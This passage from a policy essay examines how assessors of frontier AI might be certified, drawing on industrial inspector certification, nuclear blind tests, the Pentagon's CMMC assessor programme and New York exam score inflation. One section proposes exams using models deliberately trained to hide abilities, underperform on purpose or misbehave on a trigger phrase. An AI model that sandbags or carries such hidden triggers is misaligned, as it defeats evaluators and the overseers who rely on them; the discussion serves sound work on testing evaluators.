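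This is a much bigger job than the accord's third layer. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming the developer's. They would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also examine the company as a whole, including systems it uses only internally.

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence they justify. The first level is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. The second, a near-term goal for the leading companies, involves more access and less reliance on the company's word. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out deception by the company about anything important. The accord gives no comparable scale, so a signatory could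 describe a shallow audit in the same terms as a deep one.

An auditor needs different skills at different levels of the scale. At the first level, much of the skill is in testing a system and reading what the developer supplies. Someone trying to detect deception would also need an investigator's skills, such as comparing what staff say with the logs, and a single exam could hardly cover both sets of skills.

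#### Certifying people or accrediting organisations

To keep standards high, Brundage and colleagues recommend a Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program with "tiered certifications and specialty endorsements". The recommendation leaves unclear whether an "auditor" is a person or an organisation. Tiers and endorsements resemble the qualifications of individuals, such as a pilot's licence with a rating for a particular aircraft. But Brundage and colleagues also write of growing a supply of "audit providers", and they suggest that an organisation lacking some of the necessary expertise could use subcontractors or join a consortium, which points to judging the competence of teams.

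A second recommendation, which more clearly concerns organisations, is to set up a non-profit "auditor of auditors". It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards.

Financial auditing combines controls on organisations with controls on individuals. The PCAOB registers and inspects accounting firms, which answer for their audits and conflicts of interest. State boards license individual accountants, who must pass a national exam. A professional institute writes the exam, and universities and commercial schools prepare candidates for it. An AI scheme that accredited only organisations would have no obvious place for an independent exam, because it could ask each organisation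 to vouch for its own staff. A scheme that certified only individuals would do little about an organisation's dependence on a client.

Some of the proposal's contributors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, have a stake in the outcome because their employers might seek accreditation. The paper notes that authorship does not imply endorsement by an employer. Doing this work makes the contributors well placed to describe it, but they could unintentionally write criteria that their own organisations meet easily.

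Another approach certifies the AI product. Desai points to a joint offering from AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, a company that runs a certification for AI agents called AIUC-1. The offering combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established type of report on a company's security controls, and repeats the technical tests every quarter. The certificate describes the agent, so a buyer would still have to ask who tested it. Desai likewise says that better methods do not guarantee credible results unless the assessors have the expertise and independence to be trusted.

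#### Cooling-off periods and the supply of auditors

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues would require them to disclose their financial relationships and would use standard terms of engagement to stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, and recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction.

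A cooling-off period would delay someone trained at a developer who wants to move into auditing, but it might also slow the growth in audit providers that the paper calls for "at a rapid pace". The summary of the proposal does not specify how long the period would last or whether it would bar them from auditing all developers or only their former employer. The second rule would be much less restrictive, since they could audit competitors in the meantime.

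### Who taught the assessor

All these texts leave out one fact about the assessor that matters for a credential.

| Text | Persons or organisations? | Rule on the developer's former staff | Who trained the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Not specified | None | Not mentioned |
| EU code of practice | Either can be an evaluator | No waiting period | Not mentioned |
| UK roadmap | Persons first | None yet | Training features as a way to build skills, not as a conflict |
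| California's SB 53 | Not specified | None | Not mentioned |
| Brundage and colleagues | Organisations, and possibly persons | Cooling-off period | Not in the summary of the proposal |

This omission does limited harm to assessor independence, because the better evidence of bias concerns money, selection and career hopes, and several of the texts cover at least one of those. But cooling-off periods and tests of financial dependence are designed for employees, owners and contractors. They could easily miss someone who spent six months on an outside fellowship learning evaluation from a developer's researchers, then left with no shares or job offer.

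The omission matters more for competence. Under the EU code, three years' relevant professional experience can count as a sign of expertise, and an evaluator could have gained all of it at the developer whose model she is about to test. Those years would not reveal any gaps in what the developer had taught her. An independent exam might, but none of these rules requires one, so for now a developer that wanted to check would have to set its own test for the person evaluating its model.

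## Industrial inspectors certified by their own employers

An AI developer that set its own test for evaluators would be doing what many industrial companies already do. In much of non-destructive testing, which means finding flaws in welds, pipes and aircraft parts without damaging them, an employer may train, examine and certify the people who inspect its own products. An ultrasonic inspector, for example, sends sound into the metal and judges from the echoes whether it contains a crack. The precedent is useful because many certified inspectors later took blind tests, in which only the examiners knew how many flaws there were and where.

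### Two ways to certify an inspector

SNT-TC-1A is a recommended practice from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT). According to ASNT's *Explaining Employer-Based Certification Programs*, an employer turns the recommendations into its own binding procedure, called a written practice, and trains, examines and certifies its staff under it. The employer's Level III, an inspector at the highest of three grades, approves the procedure. An employer may adapt the recommendations, but ASNT does not let it drop training, experience, testing or recertification altogether.

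ISO 9712 is the international standard for certification by an independent body, which must itself meet ISO/IEC 17024. The British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing is one such body, and UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) shows that it is accredited for this work. Canada's government runs another, and Natural Resources Canada's *Rules of Implementation* (2024) detail its requirements. The table shows how one entry-grade ultrasonic inspector would go through each system.

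| Step | SNT-TC-1A | ISO 9712 in Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Her employer writes them | The standard and the certification body set them |
| Training | Her employer arranges it | A recognised school teaches her for at least eight days |
| Experience | Her employer sets the amount and records it | Her employer, her supervisor and a certified sponsor vouch for at least 45 days |
| Exam | Her employer, or a school acting for it, examines her | The certification body sets written and practical exams |
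| Certificate | Her employer issues it | The certification body issues it |
| Permission to work | Her employer gives it | Her employer gives it |

The employer takes the last step in both systems because, as the Standards Council of Canada explains, an ISO 9712 certificate attests only to general competence. The International Committee for Non-Destructive Testing (ICNDT, 2012) tells employers in its guide to the standard to check that each job falls within the inspector's certificate and to arrange more training or exams if it does not. Employers can therefore teach their own inspectors under ISO 9712. But according to ICNDT's notes on the 2012 edition, an examiner authorised by the certification body supervises the certificate exam, using questions and flawed samples that the body has approved.

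Some industries mix employer certification with independent exams. Since 2003 the American code for boilers and pressure vessels has let employers use an independent programme's exam to meet the exam requirements of their own written practice. In British aviation, the CAA's *CAP 747 Mandatory Requirements for Airworthiness* (2021) accepts either an independent examiner or one that the employer has authorised.

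Training schools have a smaller role under SNT-TC-1A. They may run exams for an employer, but ASNT has warned in an advisory that some have issued certificates themselves, which only an employer may do. In one case, a school had twice renewed an inspector's certificate based on his continued performance at work. ASNT asked how a school could confirm his performance when it did not supervise him.

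Schools can also influence who gets an independent certificate. In Canada, an experienced inspector with a foreign certificate must pass a recognised school's end-of-course tests before she can sit the certification exams. If she fails her only attempt, she must take the course. The school that marks her test may therefore gain a customer by failing her, even though it has no say in the certification exams.

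### Blind tests in the nuclear industry

In the 1970s and early 1980s, inspectors at American nuclear plants had trouble finding the fine cracks that corrosion and stress produce in stainless steel pipes. After large pipes leaked, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began in 1982 to require inspectors to show they could find such cracks. They took the test at a centre run by the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit whose members include most American power companies. Some of the test samples were cracked pipes that plants had taken out of service.

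EPRI's *Nondestructive Evaluation* (2008) reports that 182 candidates attended 27 classes between September 1985 and July 1987. Nearly all of them already held a full certificate at one of the two higher grades under the employer-based system. On the first attempt, between 19% and 34% passed the crack detection test, and only 18% passed the full set of written and practical tests.

The test still covered only one kind of crack. In 1989 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers added a general requirement for blind tests, called Appendix VIII, to its code for nuclear plants. According to Inspectioneering Journal (2012), the industry formed the Performance Demonstration Initiative in 1991 to implement it, with EPRI as administrator. Testing began in 1994. In 1999 the NRC made Appendix VIII mandatory and phased it in through November 2002. Inspectors who look for stress corrosion cracks must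 pass again every three years.

Employers still certified inspectors, but inspectors now also had to pass a practical test. The employers kept considerable influence over the test, since the power companies organised and paid for the programme. The NRC meets the programme's staff regularly to check that the tests comply with the code.

#### How the test works

Each candidate examines a set of samples, some with flaws and some without. The pass mark depends on the number of flaws. A candidate may have to find all of five, eight of ten or 14 of 20, and must also avoid too many false alarms. The designers wanted weak inspectors to have little chance of passing by luck. They used the binomial formula, which gives the chance that an inspector finds at least C of M flaws if she has the same chance p of finding each one:

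P(pass) = the sum, for k from C to M, of [M! / (k!(M − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)^(M − k)

This gives the following chances of passing, before counting false alarms:

| Chance of finding each flaw | 5 of 5 | 8 of 10 | 14 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5% | 6% |
| 74% | 22% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 59% | 93% | Over 99% |

An inspector who misses half the flaws will almost certainly fail any of these tests, but a good inspector who finds 90% of flaws will also fail the shortest test about four times in ten. The designers accepted this because a pass mark of four out of five would have passed about 19% of inspectors who miss half the flaws, which they considered too many. With so few samples, no pass mark could reliably pass good inspectors and fail poor ones.

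#### What the pass rates mean

Two members of the NRC's staff, Cumblidge and D’Agostino, in *Calculating Inspector Probability of Detection Using Performance Demonstration Program Pass Rates*, analysed results from 2011 to 2014. Candidates had up to three attempts a year. These are the figures for manual ultrasonic inspection:

| Test | Candidates | Passed first time | Passed within three attempts |
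|---|---|---|---|
| Stainless steel with stress corrosion cracks | 65 | 63% | 82% |
| The same, requalification | 110 | 57% | 83% |
| Stainless steel without these cracks | 60 | 48% | 80% |
| Ferritic steel | 125 | 50% | 81% |
| Repairs made by adding weld metal | 44 | 73% | 86% |
| Welds between different metals | 16 | 81% | 100% |

A 50% pass rate could mean that half the candidates are perfect and half are useless, or that all of them find about 74% of the flaws in a ten-flaw test. Retests help distinguish these cases, because after three attempts the total share who had passed would still be 50% in the first case but 87.5% in the second. The real totals are mostly just above 80%, even though some people who failed never tried again, so most candidates were probably reasonably skilled. Cumblidge and D'Agostino conservatively estimate that inspectors who pass find 75–85% of flaws under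 laboratory conditions.

The requalification results suggest that many failures were probably bad luck. If the first test had removed many bad inspectors, those who passed should have done better the next time, but they did slightly worse. The NRC's staff concluded that a failed requalification did not by itself cast doubt on the inspector's earlier work.

So the low pass rates are weaker evidence against employers' certificates than they first appear. They are still evidence, because a client couldn't tell from an inspector's certificate that she misses a quarter of the flaws in good conditions. Results were also much worse in the 1980s than recently, when candidates had years of experience of what the test required.

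### Would independent certification have done better?

Most of the nuclear candidates in the 1980s held certificates from their employers, and there was no matching group with independent certificates, so these figures can't be used to compare the two. Results from elsewhere suggest that independent certification would not have solved the problem.

In a British trial that EPRI summarises, 16 well-qualified ultrasonic operators looked for 20 defects in specially made samples. The best three found 14 and the worst found six. In a second trial, 30 operators found about 50% of defects on average. John Thompson, who reported on that trial, added that 30–40% of candidates failed when renewing their certificates under Britain's independent scheme, although most had taken refresher training. In the American Petroleum Institute's blind tests, candidates passed 136 out of 295.

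ICNDT's guide describes a later international specification for blind tests, ISO/TS 11774. According to the specification, a certificate followed by training on the job may not give enough confidence for safety-critical inspections, whether the certificate comes from an employer or an independent body. Candidates must already hold a certificate, then show that they can find and measure flaws with the particular procedure they will use. Passing qualifies them only for that procedure.

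### What employers know and what they cannot see

The best argument for employer certification is that inspection work is specific to each employer's parts and equipment. A company that makes turbine blades knows which alloys it uses, where cracks usually start and how its scanners behave. A general exam may cover none of this. In the first British trial, operators did well on simple shapes and worse on complicated ones, which supports the argument. EPRI's summary concludes that a general procedure and a general qualification do not guarantee reliable results.

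Employers also know who has been doing the work recently. In a study of US Air Force engine workshops, researchers compared three pairs of inspectors who looked for cracks with fluorescent dye. Each pair used the same test pieces and production line. The inspectors who did this work for most or all of the week found 76%, 50% and 81% of the cracks, while those who did it occasionally found 60%, 30% and 59%. Length of experience had no clear relationship with performance. An employer can see from its rota that somebody has not inspected an engine for months, but an independent body that renews certificates every few years cannot.

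However, the same study found problems that the employer should have prevented. Some workshops had unsuitable materials and lamps that were too dim. On one set of test pieces, detection rose from 18% under the dimmest lamp to 50% under the brightest. The workshops could have measured their lamps at any time, but they could not easily tell how many cracks they were missing without test pieces containing known cracks.

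The main weakness in the case for employer certification is that an employer can see whether an inspector follows the procedure and writes clear reports, but usually not whether she has missed a flaw. Real flaws are rare in many jobs, and an inspector who misses one usually has the same record as a colleague who had nothing to find. EPRI makes a similar point about learning, which requires feedback on results. It cites research on 32 candidates for the nuclear tests, in which more years of experience was not associated with better performance.

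An employer could address this with its own blind test, but it would have an incentive to make the test easy, because every inspector who fails costs it money and may be unable to work. An outside test can also improve what employers teach. Detection of flaws in stainless steel pipes improved substantially between 1981 and 2001. EPRI attributes the improvement to better training and procedures, and rules out certification because the certificates had hardly changed.

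### Planted faults in AI models

AI evaluators also seldom learn what they have missed. If an evaluator reports that a model has no dangerous hacking ability, and nobody later uses the model for an attack, she may have been right or the ability may have stayed hidden. Three years of such reports would look like experience on an application without showing how often she was wrong.

A written exam can check whether a candidate knows that a model may underperform on purpose and can name methods for detecting it. To find out whether she can detect it, an examiner could give her several models, some of which the examiner had trained to conceal an ability or to misbehave when a particular phrase appears. She would not know how many had faults. Her answers would show how often she found the faults, which kinds she missed, and how often she reported a fault in a sound model.

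False alarms need their own limit, since a candidate could find every fault by calling every model faulty. The American Welding Society's *NDE Personnel Qualification and Performance to AWS Structural and Bridge Welding Codes* combines detection and false alarms in one rating, ½(1 + D − F), where D is the share of flaws a candidate detects and F is her rate of false indications. She needs a rating of at least 0.90, with D at least 0.87 and F no more than 0.15. A candidate with D of 0.90 and F of 0.15 meets both separate limits but fails because her rating is only 0.875. An AI exam could use the same formula with different thresholds, depending on whether a missed fault or a false alarm would do more harm.

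Setting the difficulty of an exam would be harder for AI evaluators than for industrial inspectors. Inspectors can measure a crack in millimetres and plot how detection improves with size, but a model's hidden ability has no obvious size. An examiner could instead try each faulty model on experienced evaluators from several organisations and record how many found the fault. That would rank the models by difficulty, though only for the methods those evaluators used.

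The exam answers would also leak easily. EPRI keeps the exact sizes of its test flaws confidential, and ICNDT advises certification bodies to hold as many small samples as possible so that candidates cannot pass on what they saw. A candidate could give away an AI model's fault in one sentence, such as "the fourth one fails on purpose when you mention safety". Examiners would have to replace their models often or vary the faults between candidates, which would add to the work of running the practical exam in any certification scheme.

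Blind testing gives an examiner less room to favour a former student, because she checks whether the candidate correctly identified which models have planted faults instead of judging a written report. EPRI's centre ran classes and tests in the same programme in the 1980s, and most candidates still failed the first time. But a developer that supplied the models could still favour its former staff by planting only the faults its own course covers. People with different training should therefore choose the faults, and nobody who teaches candidates should know which ones are in use.

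A good exam result would still come from artificial conditions. Planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training, so examiners should include some real ones if developers will release them, as the nuclear programme did with cracked pipes from working plants. Cumblidge and D'Agostino report notable failures in the field despite the blind tests, and investigators often named human error as a contributing cause. An evaluator who finds nine of ten faults in a quiet exam may find fewer when she has four days before a launch and the developer decides which logs she can read.

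## Cybersecurity assessors for US defence contractors

In 2020 the US Department of Defense set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether contractors protect the government information on their computers. Nuclear inspectors already had a trade and a certificate when their industry added an outside test, but nobody yet held a credential for this work, so the department had to create the occupation as well as the exam. The first people to train assessors also certified them.

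About 200,000 companies supply the department, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that these companies did not consistently apply the security measures their contracts required. CMMC sorts contracts into three levels by how sensitive the information is. Companies at Level 1 assess themselves every year against 15 requirements. Level 2 has 110 requirements, and companies that handle defence-related information at this level need an outside assessment every three years. Government assessors handle Level 3, which adds 24 requirements. The new occupation exists to carry out the outside assessments at Level 2.

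### Who does what

*Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (eCFR, 2024), the federal rule at 32 CFR Part 170, divides the programme's work among several organisations. GAO counted them in December 2025.

| Organisation | Job | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation body (The Cyber AB) | Authorises and accredits assessment firms | 1 |
| Certification body (now ISACA) | Writes exam blueprints, approves courses, examines and certifies people | 1 |
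| Publishing partners | Write the course material from the certification body's blueprints | 11 |
| Training providers | Teach the courses | 46 |
| Assessment firms | Assess contractors and issue their certificates | 92 |

The rule allows only one accreditation body and one certification body at a time. An American accreditor other than The Cyber AB, the accreditation body, must accredit the assessor exams under ISO/IEC 17024. The assessment firms come under ISO/IEC 17020, which covers inspection bodies. Before a firm can assess anyone, government assessors must also check its own computer systems against the Level 2 requirements.

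### From the first course to the first assessment

A network security specialist who wants to become an assessor starts with a course for the entry credential, CMMC Certified Professional. She can choose among the approved training providers but cannot study alone or take a similar course at a university. According to the Cyber AB's *Training and Instruction*, only training with an approved instructor counts, and providers must use the approved curriculum.

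She then takes the certification body's exam and undergoes a government background investigation. The entry credential lets her advise contractors preparing for an assessment and join an assessment team, but a certified assessor has to make all the final decisions.

To become a CMMC Certified Assessor, she needs three years' experience in cybersecurity, one year in assessment or audit, and a qualification that the department recognises. She takes a second course from an approved provider and passes a second exam. Both credentials last three years.

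An assessment firm can now put her on a team, which must include at least two certified assessors. One of them leads the team and needs five years' experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit. The team examines the contractor's systems against the 110 requirements, using only the firm's equipment or the contractor's own tools. A certified assessor from outside the team checks the results before the firm uploads them to a government database. If the contractor meets the requirements, the firm issues its certificate.

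A more experienced colleague therefore supervises her first assessment, and the firm must also observe how its teams work. But the rule does not require a blind test on a system with planted weaknesses, similar to the nuclear industry's blind test.

#### How independent is the exam?

The exam is fairly independent of any one training company, because dozens of them teach the course and none of them decides who passes. It is less independent of the course itself, because candidates have to take it and the certification body approves both the companies that write it and those that teach it. The Institute for Credentialing Excellence forbids certifiers to accredit courses that lead to their own exams, so it would not allow this arrangement. ISO/IEC 17024, however, lets a certifier require a course if this does not compromise impartiality.

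The certification body writes the blueprints before publishers write courses to match them. This gives some protection that an end-of-course test lacks, since such a test takes its questions from the lessons. The exam and the course could still omit the same part of the job, because one organisation draws up the blueprints for both. That risk is probably small in CMMC, where the government publishes all 110 requirements and a guide to assessing each one. It would be larger in AI evaluation, which has no agreed list of what an evaluator must check.

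Even a fixed list of requirements goes out of date. The government's standards agency revised the 110 requirements in May 2024, but CMMC still uses the old version. Officials at The Cyber AB and its certifying arm told GAO that they could need up to a year to update the training and exams after the government settled the new rules. If an AI exam took a year to update, it would test evaluators on models that developers had already replaced.

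### How training and certification came apart

In March 2020 the US Department of Defense signed a memorandum with a new non-profit, the CMMC Accreditation Body, renamed The Cyber AB in 2022. The memorandum covered accreditation, certification, training and assessment. Inside Cybersecurity, a trade publication, reported that the body's board members had spent five months training and certifying the first provisional assessors.

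The board members therefore had a reason to grade generously. The programme could not start without assessors, and a high failure rate would have reflected badly on their teaching. Their organisation would also decide which firms could employ the people they passed. Inside Cybersecurity does not report that anyone passed undeservedly, so the concern was about the arrangement itself.

In November 2020 the department replaced the memorandum with a contract under which it paid the body nothing. Inside Cybersecurity obtained the terms through a freedom of information request. The body had to:

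- put its assessor and training programmes into separate business units;
- submit a plan by the end of March 2021 for handling conflicts of interest among its own people, assessment firms, assessors and trainers;
- show the department all its plans for raising revenue;
- obtain ISO/IEC 17024 accreditation for its certifying arm within 25 months of registration.

Separate business units can still answer to the same board and depend on the same income. In September 2022 The Cyber AB moved its certifying arm into a separate legal entity (Edwards, 2022, *The Cyber AB Unveils Cybersecurity Assessor and Instructor Certification Body*). But the new entity was a wholly owned subsidiary, according to The Cyber AB's *Cybersecurity Assessor and Instructor Certification Organization*. When the federal rule took effect in December 2024, it made The Cyber AB, as the accreditation body, responsible for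 ensuring that its own subsidiary, the certification body, complied with ISO/IEC 17024.

That ended in December 2025, when The Cyber AB transferred the role to ISACA, the association that also certifies AI auditors. The two organisations planned to complete the handover by 1 April 2026. Moving the two roles from separate business units to separate owners had taken five years. ISACA linked its appointment to growing shortages of assessors, so separating the roles may not have been the main reason for the change.

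ISACA may earn money from the same person twice, because two of its existing credentials, CISA and CISM, are among the qualifications that candidates can use to become assessors. Candidates can choose other qualifications, which makes the arrangement easier to defend. ISACA also told its existing training partners to expect "significant opportunity" in the programme. The rule makes ISACA responsible for training as well as for testing and certifying, but it separates the staff who do each job.

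### What the rule forbids

The rule gave the certification body until 16 December 2025 to obtain ISO/IEC 17024 accreditation. It also requires the body to have different people handle testing, training and certification. Individuals face several further limits, some of which come from the conduct policies in eCFR's *Accreditation Body*.

| Person | Forbidden activity | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Certified instructor | Helping to write the exam, or supervising it | While she is an instructor |
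| Instructor | Advising companies on CMMC | While she is an instructor |
| Assessor | Assessing a company that she helped to prepare for CMMC | Three years |
| Former employee or director of the accreditation body | Working with the body or taking any part in the programme | One year |

The ban on instructors writing the exam closes a gap in ISO/IEC 17024, which does not stop them from writing questions for their own students' exam. However, an instructor could start writing questions as soon as she stops teaching. She would still know what her last class had covered, and her former students might sit the exam she wrote.

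This ban is also stricter than in American laboratory medicine, where teachers help write the exam. CMMC can do without current instructors because many other people understand network security. A comparable ban in AI evaluation could exclude much of the available expertise, since the people who invented the tests often teach them.

The three-year bar on assessing a former client is longer than the usual two years for auditors of management systems, and the text includes no alternative safeguard. A consultant who helped a shipbuilder prepare for assessment in June 2026 could not assess the company until June 2029. Instructors may also serve on assessment teams, under the same conflict-of-interest policies.

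The bar covers consultants but does not mention former employees. Someone who ran the shipbuilder's network for five years and then joined an assessment firm would fall outside its wording. The general duty to avoid conflicts of interest should stop her from assessing her old network, but it sets no fixed period. A rule for AI evaluators would need to mention past employment.

The department can review the accreditation body's decisions and evaluate alleged conflicts of interest, according to eCFR's *Government Roles and Responsibilities*. This oversight matters because contractors and assessors who distrust the accreditation body cannot go to a competitor.

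The rule also names the 2012 editions of both international standards. ANAB announced new editions of both in April 2026. Accreditors are due to stop using the old edition of ISO/IEC 17024 in March 2029. Unless the department amends the rule by then, the rule will require an accreditation that nobody offers.

### Too few assessors

By December 2025, 633 people had become certified assessors, and 290 of them could lead a team. GAO also counted 1,339 certified professionals, meaning people who had reached at least the first stage. The number of assessment firms rose from 92 to 103 by May 2026, as Host (2026) reported in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*.

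Estimates of demand are much larger. Todd Gagnon, who runs the programme at ISACA, estimated that more than 100,000 companies will eventually need Level 2 certification. He told DefenseScoop that the number of professionals was "nowhere near adequate". Payam Pourkhomami, who heads a technology company that does not carry out assessments, told Host that roughly 1% of 100,000 companies had the certification, which would be about 1,000.

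If 100,000 companies needed an assessment every three years, firms would have to complete about 33,000 a year. Each of the 290 lead assessors would have to lead about 115, or more than two a week. The department expected demand to build up gradually. Coalfire Federal's *CFR 32 Digest* (2024) gives the department's projections as 135 assessments in the first year and 4,452 in the fourth, apparently for medium and large companies only. The 290 lead assessors could handle the fourth-year total by leading about 15 assessments each. How severe the shortage is therefore depends largely on how many small companies need an outside assessment.

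AI evaluation would have far fewer clients than CMMC. Only six companies signed the White House accord, and even assessing all of them every year would take a small fraction of CMMC's workforce. The difficulty is finding people with the right skills who have no close ties to any of the six.

#### Did the separation slow supply?

Nobody appears to have measured this. The programme's early figures look bad. The 2020 contract set targets of 360 trained assessors by the end of fiscal 2021 and 1,500 in fiscal 2022, but in December 2025 there were still fewer than 750. In December 2021 GAO reported that the department had planned to try CMMC on up to 15 purchases in fiscal 2021 but had not yet included it in any, partly because of delays in certifying assessors.

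These delays began while the accreditation body was reorganising its training and certification, so the reorganisation may have contributed. The change of certification body in early 2026 was also awkwardly timed, a few months before the department planned to make outside assessments a general requirement.

But other causes probably mattered more. The department redesigned the whole programme in November 2021, finished the rule in October 2024 and began adding the requirements to contracts only in November 2025. Until then, few people had a good commercial reason to pay for two courses and two exams. The experience requirements and background investigations would also have limited the number of assessors, whoever ran the training. Some delays affected firms more than individual assessors. In December 2025, 14 organisations had passed the government's check of their systems but still lacked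 authorisation, and another 14 were waiting for the check.

Separating the exam from the training may have increased the supply of training. The certification body left the teaching to others, so 46 companies could offer courses, and together they could probably provide more places than one organisation could have.

### Complaints and the suspension

Contractors complained mostly about cost and waiting times. In 2021 the department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. The Small Business Administration later put the cost of outside certification at up to about $593,800 for a small firm, according to the law firm Troutman (2026). The figures differ so much that they probably cover different things. A company may have to buy new equipment and rewrite its procedures before an assessor arrives, and those expenses can exceed the assessor's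 fee.

A-LIGN, a compliance company that carries out assessments, warned that smaller firms might struggle to provide the three certified assessors each assessment requires, two on the team and one to review quality. The rule offers no exemption for small firms. The third assessor makes errors easier to catch, but this leaves one fewer assessor available for other work.

GAO criticised the department for having no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials replied that a shortage was outside their control and that senior leaders could waive the requirement. GAO objected that waivers would not address the shortage and that using them often could undermine the programme. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to write a plan.

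A 2025 audit by the department's inspector general also found that the department had not effectively implemented its procedures for authorising assessment firms, according to Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026). DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) recommended, among other things, requiring The Cyber AB to verify the employment status of the certified assessors at each authorised firm. A sound exam is little help to a client if nobody checks that the firm employs the people who passed it.

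On 13 July 2026 the War Department (2026) suspended the next phase of the programme, which would have made outside assessments a general requirement from November. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said the costs were too high for small businesses and that there were too few assessors to meet the deadline. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), a second memo told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from solicitations and existing contracts. People who had paid to become assessors immediately lost much of the demand for their work.

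A new task force asked industry for comments and received more than 1,100 responses. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that over half supported the pause. Davies said the programme should become more dynamic and rely less on assessments of a company at one moment. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer at the department, disagreed with loosening the standard. The task force outlined short- and medium-term steps in late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

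During the pause, the department relies on companies' self-assessments and on evaluations by government staff. Contractors' self-assessed scores have reached a record high, but *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the contractors doubt the figures.

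## Exams marked by the candidates' own teachers

American defence contractors doubt the security scores they have given themselves, and a similar distrust underlies the rules that keep trainers away from exams. These rules assume that some teachers would otherwise pass students who should fail. ISO/IEC 17024, for instance, bars examiners from testing people they have trained unless the certifier can show how it controls the conflict of interest. New York's high schools offer an unusually good test of the assumption about teachers, because for years they marked their own students' final exams.

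### Bunching at the pass mark

Students in New York's public high schools have to pass the Regents exams, a set of statewide tests, to graduate. Scores run from 0 to 100, and in the 2000s the most important cutoffs were 55 for the lowest diploma and 65 for the standard one. Most of the exams combine multiple-choice questions with essays or other open questions. Teachers at the student's own school marked the exams, though the marker was not necessarily the student's own teacher.

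Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, examined 1.6 million exams that about 515,000 New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. They estimated the number of inflated scores from the pattern of results, using a method known as bunching. When a large group takes an exam, the number of people at each score normally changes smoothly from one score to the next. If teachers lift some students over the pass mark, too few students will score just below it and too many at or just above it.

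Suppose the pass mark is 65, and the rest of the results suggest that about 100 students should get each score from 60 to 65. In fact only 58 students get each score from 60 to 64, which makes 290 instead of 500, and another 290 get exactly 65. So 210 students are missing below the pass mark, and there are 190 too many at it. Both numbers estimate the same thing with some random error, so the researchers take the average:

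inflated scores ≈ ½ × [(500 − 290) + (290 − 100)] = 200

That is 33% of the 600 students expected to score between 60 and 65, or 40% of the 500 who should have failed. The real calculation works the same way, using a curve fitted to all scores except those near the pass marks.

By the first of these measures, teachers inflated 43.9% of the scores near a pass mark, or about 6% of all exams. Among schools, the rate for scores near a pass mark ranged from about 24% at the 10th percentile to 56% at the 90th, and no sizeable group of schools had a rate near zero.

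Students could not have produced this pattern by aiming for 65, because only the markers had the charts that convert raw points into final scores. Teachers would have corrected some real mistakes, since the state required a second marking of maths and science exams that scored between 60 and 64. But honest re-marking would also have lowered some scores and pushed others well past the pass mark, whereas almost all the surplus in those subjects was at exactly 55 or 65.

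Bunching detects only inflation aimed at the pass mark. A teacher who gave every student three extra points would leave the curve smooth, so the true amount of generous marking could be higher than bunching suggests. The method also needs a lot of scores. If a certification body examined 60 AI evaluators a year, its accreditor could not tell whether a gap below the pass mark was due to inflation or chance.

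### Other schools' teachers take over the marking

In February 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* published an analysis of the suspicious scores. That May, the state told schools to stop re-marking exams that had fallen just short of passing. In June 2012 about half of New York City's high schools tried central marking, in which teachers from other schools marked the papers at a few shared sites. By June 2013 all the city's high schools used it. The table gives the share of scores near the 65 mark that teachers inflated.

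| June exams | Schools that tried central marking in 2012 | Other schools | Marking rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 73% | 62% | Own school marks and may re-mark |
| 2011 | 17% | 13% | Own school marks but may not re-mark |
| 2012 | 0.4%, not statistically different from zero | 12% | Central marking in the first group only |
| 2013 | None detected | None detected | Central marking everywhere |

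Most of the fall happened while schools still marked their own students' exams. The ban on re-marking probably caused much of it, but teachers also knew by then that journalists had noticed the scores, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

The 2012 results are better evidence about who should mark exams. Inflation disappeared in the schools that tried central marking and hardly changed in the others. The city did not choose the schools at random, but officials said they had not targeted particular schools, and the two groups had similar exam results beforehand. Dee and colleagues caution that central marking might not have been enough without the earlier ban on re-marking.

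Central marking still relied on teachers, but they marked the work of students from other schools. This is encouraging for AI evaluation, where many potential examiners also teach.

#### What inflation did to the students

To measure the effects on students, the researchers compared how outcomes changed after the reforms for students near the pass mark and students with higher scores. An inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered her chance of taking the exams required for an advanced diploma by about 10 points. The researchers think inflation helped students who might otherwise have dropped out, but let stronger students move on without a solid grasp of the basics.

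After the reforms, most students who narrowly failed retook the exam, and most of those who failed because of the stricter marking passed within two years. Some scored well above the pass mark, which suggests that they had learned more in the meantime.

A teacher might reasonably decide that a diploma would help a struggling teenager more than an accurate but failing score of 63. This reasoning is much weaker for a professional credential, because other people rely on it. An evaluator who passes without being able to detect a model's hidden ability has less reason to learn how, and the people who trust her next report bear the consequences.

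### Truck drivers and the examiners who taught them

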